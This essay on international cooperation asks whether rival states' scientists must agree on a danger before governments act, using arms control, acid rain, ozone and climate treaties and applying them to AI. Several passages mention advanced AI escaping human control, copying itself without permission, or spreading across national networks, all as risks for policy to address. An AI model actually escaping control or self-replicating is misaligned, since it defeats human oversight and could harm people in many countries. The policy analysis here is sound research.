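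A catalyst speeds up a reaction that could happen without it, so Maas's second lesson supports only the modest version of the claim, that expert agreement helps. The lesson also offers AI experts some encouragement, because if a divided group from one country could shape the 1972 treaty, specialists in military AI need not wait for every Chinese and American colleague to agree with them. Maas acknowledges key differences between the two technologies, some of which weaken the analogy considerably.

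*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine because AI has many civilian uses. A missile defence system has one purpose and needs large radars that satellites can photograph. The negotiators in 1972 still had to define how powerful a radar could be and how each side could test its anti-aircraft missiles. Software is much harder to define and inspect, and a civilian program may differ little from a military one.

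AI also differs from missile defences in military value. According to the same study, arms control depends partly on its feasibility and partly on whether states want it, which they decide by weighing a weapon's usefulness against the horror or instability it causes. Missile defences were of little use in 1972. Armed forces expect far more from AI, so the same warning about instability would have to outweigh a much greater benefit.

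In 1972 the two states that led in missile defence negotiated the limits themselves. By contrast, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, the states most active in developing autonomous weapons are blocking agreement at the United Nations talks, which proceed by consensus. It recommends that willing states write a treaty without them, as other governments did in Oslo when they banned cluster bombs, and hope that the standard spreads. That approach needs no agreement between rivals' scientists, but it would not at first bind the largest military powers.

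## What rivals' scientists would have to agree on

The claim that scientists must agree before rivals cooperate is vague unless it specifies what they must agree on. Experts can agree on one part of a threat while another remains unresolved, as American experts did before the 1972 treaty. A shared threat assessment has six parts, which the table illustrates with missile defence.

| Part | Question for the experts | Missile defence in 1972 |
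|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can the harm happen at all? | Yes, since each country's missiles could ruin the other |
| Cause | What brings it about? | On the American theory, defences that reward whoever strikes first |
| Loss | How much would each country lose? | Most of its cities |
| Trigger point | At what level does the danger become a catastrophe? | Nobody knew how large a defence would tempt a leader to strike |
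| Reach | Does the harm cross borders? | Yes, since one country's defence made the other less safe |
| Prevention | What would avert it? | A low limit on defences, equal for both sides |

Governments need these parts for different decisions. A government needs to know whether the threat exists and how great the loss could be to judge how much a remedy is worth to it. It needs to know how far the harm would reach to decide whether it should care what a rival does at home. It has to know the cause and the means of prevention before it drafts a treaty, or it may limit the wrong thing. Without some idea of the trigger point, it cannot say how much restraint is enough.

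### Harm that crosses borders

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov studied which of these parts governments need before they will make a treaty. He compared two environmental problems that governments had addressed with treaties, ozone depletion and cross-border air pollution, with two that they had not, deforestation and coral reef decline. He distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences, and concluded that reliable knowledge of its cross-border consequences was decisive and that the other kinds mattered much less.

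When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still unsure how much ozone the world had lost and what had caused the hole over Antarctica. But they knew that a thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light through and cause more skin cancer, whichever country had released the chemicals that thinned it. Scientists studying forests, by contrast, knew a good deal about how fast the trees were disappearing and why, but could not say with confidence how much clearing one country's forest harmed people in another.

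Dimitrov explains this by arguing that governments use science to work out their own interests. A government that knows how foreign factories injure its citizens can estimate what it would gain from a treaty, even if it has only a rough idea of the problem's extent. If he is right, the precondition claim is too strong in requiring agreement on a danger's size, because cooperation may depend mostly on agreement about the danger's effects across borders.

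Four cases give only limited support for that conclusion. Malaysia and other timber exporters opposed a forest convention as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and they might have done so whatever scientists had found. It is also hard to separate the effects of knowing about cross-border harm from the effects of the harm itself. Much of the damage from a ruined reef falls on the country that owns it, so governments may have had less reason to cooperate on reefs however good the science was.

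### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Dimitrov's cases are about whether governments sign a treaty. Whether they then do enough to avert a catastrophe depends on what they know about its trigger point.

Suppose two rival states can each limit their use of a dangerous technology, losing 2 points for each unit of restraint. If their total restraint falls below a threshold T, a disaster makes each lose 10 more points. Both know that T is 6. If each contributes three units, each loses 6 points and avoids the disaster. Neither gains by cheating, because a state that dropped one unit would save 2 points and lose 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own conduct alone. Zero restraint is also an equilibrium, because a state acting alone would have to give up 12 points to avoid losing 10. The states therefore face a coordination problem,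 in which each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the average is still 10, so a state that goes by averages will still give up 6 to avoid it. The two governments can also disagree about the loss. If one expects to lose 7 and the other 100, a split of three units each remains stable, because it requires only that each government's expected loss exceed 6. The same calculation covers doubt about whether the danger exists. A state that sees a 70 per cent chance that the danger is real expects to lose 7 (70 per cent of 10), and will still contribute.

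Uncertainty about the threshold, by contrast, can make restraint collapse. Let T be equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 9. Nine units would make both states completely safe, at a joint cost of 18 against a joint loss of 20. But at any total from 3 to 9, the last unit matters only if T equals that total, which is a one-in-seven chance. That unit therefore saves the state providing it about 1.43 and costs it 2, so the state gains 0.57 by dropping it. The other state makes the same calculation, and restraint falls to zero, where disaster is certain. Each unit would save the two states about 2.86 together, more than it costs, but the state that provides it gets only half of that saving.

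The states do not have to know T exactly. If scientists narrowed the range to 5, 6 or 7, each unit would save the state that provides it 3.33, and seven units would again be stable. The break-even point in this example is a range of five equally likely values.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this logic on 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varying how uncertain the threshold was. Their earlier experiments, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), had shown that people cooperate about as well when the loss is uncertain as when it is known, but that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain.

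The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips. Cooperation paid under every condition. Each player would finish with €30 if all ten bought every chip they could, and with €16 if nobody bought any.

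The experimenters told the groups either that the threshold was 150 chips or that it lay somewhere in a range centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe each had at least a 30 per cent chance of safety. With a range of 100 to 200, only one group had any chance of safety, at 7 per cent.

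Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated in advance how wide the range could be before buying another expensive chip stopped paying. Each one costs €1 and returns 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the range is *W* chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. Buying it pays only if *W* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8, so it pays when the range is 145 to 155 but not when it is 140 to 160.

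Every player in these groups had the same information. Those who faced a range of 100 to 200 agreed completely about the danger, including how uncertain it was, but still failed because they lacked a precise figure. This is strong evidence that agreement is not sufficient for cooperation. The experiment did not test what happens when two sides hear different ranges from different experts, which is the more likely situation between rivals.

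A real warning would also arrive after years of uncertainty, when bad habits have already formed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reproduced this in a game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each player in a group of six received $40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

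Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold paid in at least $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain. Four of the ten groups given the wide warning reached that amount, as did seven of the ten given the narrow one. The narrow warning clearly increased what people paid in, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from three successes to seven could be chance. Only two of the groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although that was just $22 per player.

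The players in these games were students and campus staff playing for small sums, and they could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Two governments that watch each other for decades have more ways to respond to a breach. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that where the threshold is very uncertain, states need some means of enforcement besides the danger itself, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. This also helps reconcile their results with Dimitrov's. Knowing that harm crosses borders can bring governments to negotiate, but unless they also know roughly where the threshold lies, they will probably need penalties to enforce the limits.

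### When ignorance makes agreement easier

In these games every player faces the same loss. When one country stands to lose much more than another, better science may make agreement harder. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, sought to explain why states build joint institutions for some cross-border problems but fail to for others that look similar. One condition Young thought helpful is a "veil of uncertainty". The philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Young's states know who they are but cannot foresee how a set of rules will affect them over many years, so they have reason to prefer rules they could accept whether they end up ahead or behind.

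In the two-state example, suppose the threshold is 6 units, and both states know that one of them will lose 15 in a disaster and the other 5, but not which. Each expects to lose 10, so each will pay 6 for three units. If scientists then discover which state is more exposed, the state that would lose only 5 will refuse to pay 6.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result with a formal model. They argued that coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and that countries are more alike before they learn who will suffer most. Governments should therefore negotiate early, and better scientific information may even do harm. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, reported that later papers confirmed this result, and found it intriguing at a time when governments were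 paying for more research to reduce uncertainty.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, restated the model and extended it to any number of countries. A country's payoff is its share of the benefit multiplied by everyone's total cut in pollution, minus half the square of its own cut:

πᵢ = θᵢ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ²/2

The shares θ add up to 1. With three countries, the best joint plan is for each to cut one unit. Before anyone knows the shares, each country expects a third, so its expected payoff is 3 × 1/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. If one country left, it would cut a third of a unit and the other two would cut two-thirds each. Its expected payoff would still be 0.5, so it has no reason to leave. If scientists then find that the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third country's payoff under the same plan is 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2.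 It could get 0.185 by leaving, so it leaves.

Fujita disputes the conclusion that learning is harmful. The total gain in the model is the same before and after the discovery, so the countries that benefit most can pay the others to stay. With the shares above, the first country could give 0.45 to the third and 0.1 to the second, and each of the three would do better by staying in the agreement than by leaving. Once countries can pay each other, it makes little difference whether they negotiate before or after the science is settled. The number of countries matters more. With four or more, each gains by leaving, even when none knows its share, unless the others respond by abandoning their joint cuts.

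The two states can also save their agreement after they learn who is exposed. If the less exposed state holds back two units and the other four, they give up 4 and 8 to avoid losses of 5 and 15. Some evidence suggests that people can manage such bargains. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three poor players pay the maximum in the early rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The groups kept to that pattern until the players could announce pledges, which let the rich signal that they would make up the difference.

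Rivals find unequal bargains harder to accept, and the superpowers settled on equal limits for missile defences in 1972. Neither could be sure then who would eventually lead, which may have helped them agree. Similar uncertainty favours agreement on AI, because nobody knows which country an uncontrolled system would hurt most. But both rival governments have a view about who leads in AI now, and the leader has more to give up.

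### Where AI scientists stand on each part

AI scientists have done the most work on whether the threat exists. Many, in China as well as the West, have signed statements that advanced AI could escape human control, although they disagree about how likely this is. They have also described how much could be lost, often warning of outcomes as severe as human extinction. Governments don't need a precise estimate, as long as each believes it would lose more in such an outcome than it would give up through restraint.

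An uncertain threshold also matters less when the potential loss is very large. If each state in the example stood to lose 100 instead of 10, each unit of restraint would reduce the expected loss of the state providing it by about 14, and a total of nine units would be stable even if the threshold T could be anywhere from 3 to 9. Scientists who convinced both governments that loss of control would be ruinous would therefore have less need to locate the threshold. But governments discount a loss they think improbable. A 5 per cent chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 5, which is less than the cost of three units. Governments also expect large benefits from AI, so restraint may cost them far more than 2 a unit.

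AI scientists only partly agree on what causes the danger, which limits what they can say about preventing it. In the example, both states know that a unit of restraint reduces the danger. Governments negotiating over AI would not know this about every proposed measure.

AI scientists have least addressed the trigger point, the level at which the danger begins. Climate scientists can at least express a threshold as a concentration of carbon dioxide, but AI scientists have not agreed on a scale. The danger might depend on the computing power used in training, on a system's skill at particular tasks or on how long it runs without supervision. Some scientists have proposed lines that no system should cross, such as copying itself without permission. These lines could serve as treaty terms, but they are limits people chose, much like the 2°C limit on warming in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009.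 Hurlstone and colleagues note that scientists have not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins, and that negotiators were already discussing 1.5°C a year later. A government that wants to go further with AI could argue just as easily for moving the line.

Restraint on AI also may not add up the way emissions cuts do. If the danger comes from the single most advanced system in the world, one state's extra caution cannot make up for the other's haste. Each state would still have an incentive to cheat. Suppose the two states stop at the same level, and the trigger is equally likely to lie at any of the next seven steps. A state that takes one more step gains 2 but adds only 1.43 to its own expected loss. Narrowing that range would help here too, because each step within it would carry more risk.

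Scientists have mostly asserted that harm from AI would cross borders, and few have worked out how. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the general case, which is plausible for a system that can spread through computer networks but weaker for a failure that mainly damages the company or country running the system. An official in Beijing could reasonably expect many American accidents to be of the second kind. If Dimitrov's finding carries over from the environment to AI, how harm would cross borders is the most important question to answer. American and Chinese specialists could study together how an escaped system might move from one country's networks into the other's, even if they disagree about how likely an escape is.

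## Rivals who cooperated before their scientists agreed

Three Cold War treaties look like exceptions to the claim that scientists must agree before rivals cooperate. All three dealt with something harmful that drifted through the air from one country to another.

| Treaty | Who pushed for it | What scientists still disputed at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | American, British and Soviet leaders, under public pressure over fallout | How many people fallout would harm, and how well instruments could detect underground tests |
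| Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, 1979 | The Nordic countries and the Soviet Union | How much damage acid rain did, and how far emissions had to fall |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and the UN Environment Programme | How much ozone the world would lose, and what had caused the hole over Antarctica |

Whether these cases refute the claim depends on how much agreement it requires. In its strong form, scientists must agree that a danger exists and on how large it is, while in a weaker form they need only agree that it exists. If governments signed a treaty while scientists disputed only the size of the danger, the strong form is false, but the weaker one may still be true.

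### The nuclear test ban

Open-air nuclear tests scatter radioactive debris called fallout. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the dispute that followed. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing continued. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons, concluded that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

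A ban also raised the problem of cheating, and the two governments argued over whether scientists or politicians should deal with it first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused at first because he considered a ban a political matter. Eisenhower replied that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. The Soviets took him to mean that the experts would fill in the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible. The American position was close to the precondition claim, except that it required agreement about policing the ban rather than about the danger.

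The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists from both blocs had little trouble agreeing on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder, because distant countries can detect them only by their seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons.

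The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which William Penney, the head of the British delegation, thought would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, about 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

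Their agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new tests in Nevada had changed their estimates. Earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion seemed to be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had assumed, and the system would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a bomb exploded inside a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. In the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, American and British experts concluded that the "large hole" required them to re-examine the system agreed in Geneva. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

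Scientists from the three countries tried again in late 1959 and argued over how to average their readings. Seismic waves are weak between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source, in what seismologists call the shadow zone. The Americans included readings from this zone when they calculated the strength of their Nevada tests, which made a given explosion look weaker. The Soviets wanted to leave them out. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so the American method greatly increased the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb, which strengthened the case for inspections. Each side thus preferred the method that suited its government. The group could not agree on a joint statement and attached separate Soviet, British and American views to its report.

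The three governments suspended nuclear testing while their experts argued. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, describes the moratorium that began in 1958 as a success that ended in failure. It held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The rivals therefore limited their own weapons programmes without an agreed way to detect cheating. But the limit was voluntary, and the size of the Soviet Union's 1961 test series suggests that Moscow had been preparing it for some time.

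In 1960 the governments also came close to a treaty that would have allowed small underground tests. The United States proposed banning tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the figure, though it rejected a fixed quota of inspections and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts converted magnitude *m* into explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, so they took 4.75 to mean about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons at the Nevada site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, because seismic waves start and travel differently in different rock. Neither government knew that the threshold they had agreed on would have restricted Soviet testing much more than American testing.

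Public alarm and the Cuban missile crisis changed the politics of a test ban. In 1962 scientists found that fallout had raised radioactivity significantly around the world, and several warned about iodine-131 in milk. That autumn three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed automatic recording stations, which could detect underground tests without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the idea, but the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections. Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

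In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a Western proposal, which he had rejected the year before, to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. In Moscow the Americans made a last attempt at a complete ban and tried to arrange a meeting between Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, and Soviet seismologists. The Soviets replied that all of theirs were away or unavailable. Ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. It required no inspections because each country could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory.

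The treaty is good evidence against the strong form of the claim, because the governments acted before anyone had settled the dispute between Pauling and Teller over how many people fallout would harm. It is consistent with the weaker form, since by then scientists could measure the debris in many countries and no longer had to argue about whether it spread.

The history of underground testing seems to support the claim that scientists must agree first, because experts could not agree on how well such tests could be detected, and governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent an earlier ban, but they also find that the perception was wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would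 be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Yet better seismology might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban in 1963, because the American military chiefs supported that year's treaty only on condition that an extensive underground test programme continued. The countries with nuclear weapons went on to carry out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades.

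### Acid rain and the science that followed a treaty

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls with rain. According to *Combatting “Acid Rain”*, the prevailing view in the 1970s was that air pollution was a local problem that tall chimneys could solve. Norway and Sweden, whose lakes were losing their fish, blamed sulphur from other countries. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) gathers the negotiators' recollections. British delegates doubted that acid rain crossed borders, while the West Germans and French argued that few countries were really interested.

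The Soviet Union took the Nordic side. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet vice-minister, recalls that a Soviet study found that far more acid reached the country from abroad than it sent west, and that the damage to farming exceeded $150 million a year. He says Soviet officials had been looking for an issue on which the West would agree to a high-level conference. Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the treaty's working group on strategies, thinks the Soviet proposal to cooperate had little to do with concern for the environment. He thinks both blocs wanted a safe subject to keep them talking as détente, the easing of Cold War tension, broke down.

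Thirty-four governments and the European Economic Community signed the convention on 13 November 1979. They promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible, because most Western countries had rejected the specific cuts the Nordic governments proposed. Such a weak promise is a poor test of the precondition claim, which concerns cooperation that goes beyond talking and exchanging data.

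The joint monitoring programme, EMEP, matters more. Governments set it up in 1977, two years before the convention, and its first results undermined the British position. The historian Rachel Rothschild, quoted in *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), says that Norway was then able to bring Western polluters to the negotiating table. So a little shared science came before the convention, which then made it permanent. At first the national laboratories' results could not be compared. The laboratories improved after exercises that tested them against each other and visits by experts from the programme's chemical centre, although some Eastern governments were slow to let the visitors in.

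Secrecy nearly kept the Soviet Union out. EMEP's models required figures for how much sulphur came from each square of a map, and Moscow feared that these would reveal where its industry was. The negotiators arranged for a centre in Moscow to run its own model and report only how much sulphur crossed each stretch of the Soviet western border, with stretches planned to be 150 kilometres long. This gave Western scientists the figures they needed without showing them the data behind them.

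EMEP used such figures to calculate how much of each country's pollution fell on every other country. In 2000, for example, about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway, of which 13,300 came from Britain and only 3,700 from Norway itself. These calculations made it harder for a government to claim that its emissions did not concern other countries.

Yet governments agreed to the first binding cuts before this science had matured. In Helsinki in 1985 about twenty countries, including the Soviet Union, promised to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. American and British officials had objected that nothing in the science justified that figure, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. According to Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, the figure came from a simple calculation at a conference in Munich,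 which showed that equipment to remove sulphur from power station smoke would cut national emissions by about 30 per cent in most countries. His government had changed sides in 1982, after news magazines reported that air pollution was killing German forests.

The Soviet Union gave up very little, because it was already replacing coal and oil with gas and planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43 per cent. Björkbom suspects that it also hoped to win over West Europeans who opposed the deployment of new American missiles. The United States, Britain, Poland and Czechoslovakia did not sign. The signatories cut their emissions by more than half, but some countries outside the agreement cut theirs by about as much, so we cannot tell how much the agreement achieved.

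The 1985 agreement counts against the strong form of the claim, because East and West accepted limits without knowing how much pollution had to be cut to protect lakes and forests. It is weaker evidence than the test ban, because the United States stayed out and the participants in the acid rain talks had mostly accepted by then that the pollution crossed borders.

Scientists from both blocs later worked on a computer model, RAINS, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* reports that negotiators used the model as a basis for later agreements. A 1994 protocol relied on critical loads, estimates of how much acid each area could absorb without harm, rather than one percentage for everybody. British scientists' work may have helped win their government's support for this protocol, but Björkbom also points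 to the government's defeat of the coal miners' union, which freed it to reorganise the energy industry.

UNECE (2019), the UN body that runs the convention, says that a good understanding of the harm was a prerequisite for agreeing on effective controls. This is easier to defend than the claim that scientists must agree before rival powers cooperate. Governments could agree on a crude cut while their scientists disagreed, but they needed shared science to decide where cutting would do the most good.

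### Haas, Litfin and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. By 1987 most specialists accepted this, but they could not say with confidence how much ozone CFCs would destroy. At least 192 chemical reactions in the atmosphere were relevant, and computer models included only some of them. Forecasts also depended on CFC sales. The models projected 90 per cent more harm to health if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

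In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural movements of air had caused it. They were still studying the question when governments met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. A month later the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the US Senate that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible.

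Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), presents the treaty as the work of an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained control of some decision-making channels. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the calculations of every other government and company. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists many members from American universities, NASA and the State Department, and a few scientists from West Germany and Britain.

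Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, replied that governments did not act on knowledge alone. According to the review *Science backs the politically correct* in India Environment Portal, she argued that rival bodies of knowledge competed during the talks and that framing and interpretation decided the outcome. She emphasized the role of "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who presented research findings to policymakers in terms that supported a policy. On this reading, the science available in 1987 was compatible with both waiting and acting. The brokers won by presenting the uncertainty as a reason for precaution, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and governments could not remove what had been emitted while they waited for proof.

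Events before the treaty favour Litfin. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European governments, which had the same published research, took milder steps. Haas's own notes include an interview with a scientist who called the opponents of regulation "Martians" with "a different standard of values", which suggests the two camps disagreed about more than chemistry. Events afterwards fit Haas better. Britain, which had resisted strict controls, set up an expert group on ozone that reported in 1987 and 1988. The twelve European Community countries agreed to ban the chemicals in March 1989, and 93 countries agreed to do the same in 1990. The two accounts may therefore explain different stages, with precaution producing the first agreement and stronger evidence helping governments to tighten it.

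Other scholars doubt the importance of science more generally. In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), Reiner Grundmann disputes both that science drove ozone policy and that governments needed a single international assessment. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner emphasises the power of companies, because they controlled the technology that could solve ozone loss.

Which of them is right matters little for the precondition claim, since even Haas did not require experts in every country to agree first. But the case is not a strong test of cooperation between rivals, because the hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, which were commercial competitors but military allies. The Soviet Union also joined, but CFCs were never central to its rivalry with the United States.

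The timing of the Montreal Protocol further weakens it as an example of cooperation before scientific agreement. Governments signed it before scientists had explained the ozone hole, but it took effect only in January 1989, after most specialists had accepted the explanation. The US Senate ratified it in 1988, unanimously according to Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator. The treaty shows that governments can sign before scientists settle the size of a danger, but not that they can sign before scientists agree the danger is real, because the negotiators already had a widely accepted theory of how CFCs destroy ozone.

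### Using the same methods for AI

Governments that cannot settle a scientific dispute over AI could try to leave the disputed issue out of a treaty, as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. The dispute then was about detecting those explosions, and omitting them did little to weaken the protection against fallout, because a deep explosion keeps most of its debris in the rock. With misalignment, the experts dispute the danger itself, so a treaty that avoided the dispute would not address that danger. It could still cover related risks on which they agree, such as letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

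Building shared science through cooperation seems more promising. An AI incident channel, for example, could give both governments a common record of failures, as EMEP did for sulphur. A company could also run an agreed test on its model and share the result without handing over the model, which would parallel the Soviet arrangement over secrecy. However, Western scientists could compare the Soviet figures with the sulphur their own stations collected. A government that receives a rival's test result has nothing similar to check it against, unless its own experts can repeat the test.

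Whether governments take precautions depends heavily on how much they must give up. Moscow accepted the 1985 sulphur cut when it was already switching to gas, and the makers of CFCs could hope to sell replacements. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a replacement for the most capable AI systems. While experts disagree, the two governments are therefore more likely to accept precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing models before release. AI experts already broadly support such precautions, so their adoption would not show whether rivals will accept, before their scientists agree, limits that require much more sacrifice.

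## Scientific agreement that did not bring cooperation

Governments can act before their scientists settle how large a danger is, as they did over fallout, sulphur and ozone. Scientists can also agree without their governments cooperating. American and Chinese scientists agree on the cause of climate change, and their governments approved the documents that record this consensus, but the two governments have never made a binding agreement with each other to cut emissions. Nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would darken and chill the Earth, is a less clear example, because Soviet and American scientists agreed less than they seemed to.

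### How governments approve climate science

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess published research. Scientists write its reports, and according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), experts review the first draft, experts and governments the second, and governments the third. Delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They approve a sentence only if no government maintains an objection, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. The long chapters go through a lighter procedure called acceptance, in which governments do not discuss each line but affirm that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024).

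De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that approving the IPCC's summaries gives governments ownership of the findings. It also gives them a chance to soften the message. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the 2023 summary. But after approving a summary, a government cannot easily claim that foreign scientists imposed the findings on it. Scientists from rival countries also share the work. Susan Solomon, an American, and Qin Dahe, who is Chinese, co-led the group that wrote the 2007 report on the physical science.

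Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) and Carbon Brief's *IPCC* both show that the IPCC's finding that humans cause warming became firmer with every report. The percentages below are the IPCC's definitions of its terms.

| Report | Finding | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of an enhanced greenhouse effect is unlikely for a decade or more | Signed the UN Framework Convention in 1992, without binding cuts |
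| 1995 | The evidence suggests a discernible human influence | Agreed binding cuts for richer countries at Kyoto in 1997; China had no target and the United States never ratified |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely (over 66%) caused most of the recent warming | Brought the Kyoto Protocol into force in 2005 without the United States |
| 2007 | Very likely (over 90%) | Made voluntary pledges at Copenhagen in 2009 |
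| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely (over 95%) to be the dominant cause | Agreed in Paris in 2015 that each country would set its own target |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal | Continued under the Paris Agreement, which the United States left in January 2026 |

Governments agreed to their strictest emissions limits, in the Kyoto Protocol, when the evidence only suggested a human influence on the climate. When the IPCC was almost certain of that influence, they adopted the Paris Agreement, which let each country choose its own target but covered far more countries than Kyoto.

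For a while the two largest emitters acted together. In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced that the United States would cut emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025 and that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Both governments formally joined the Paris Agreement on the same day in 2016. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in 2026, when his administration also announced plans to leave the Framework Convention and the IPCC. China promised in 2025 to bring its greenhouse gas emissions 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. The American reversals followed changes of president, while the science that American officials had approved became more certain throughout.

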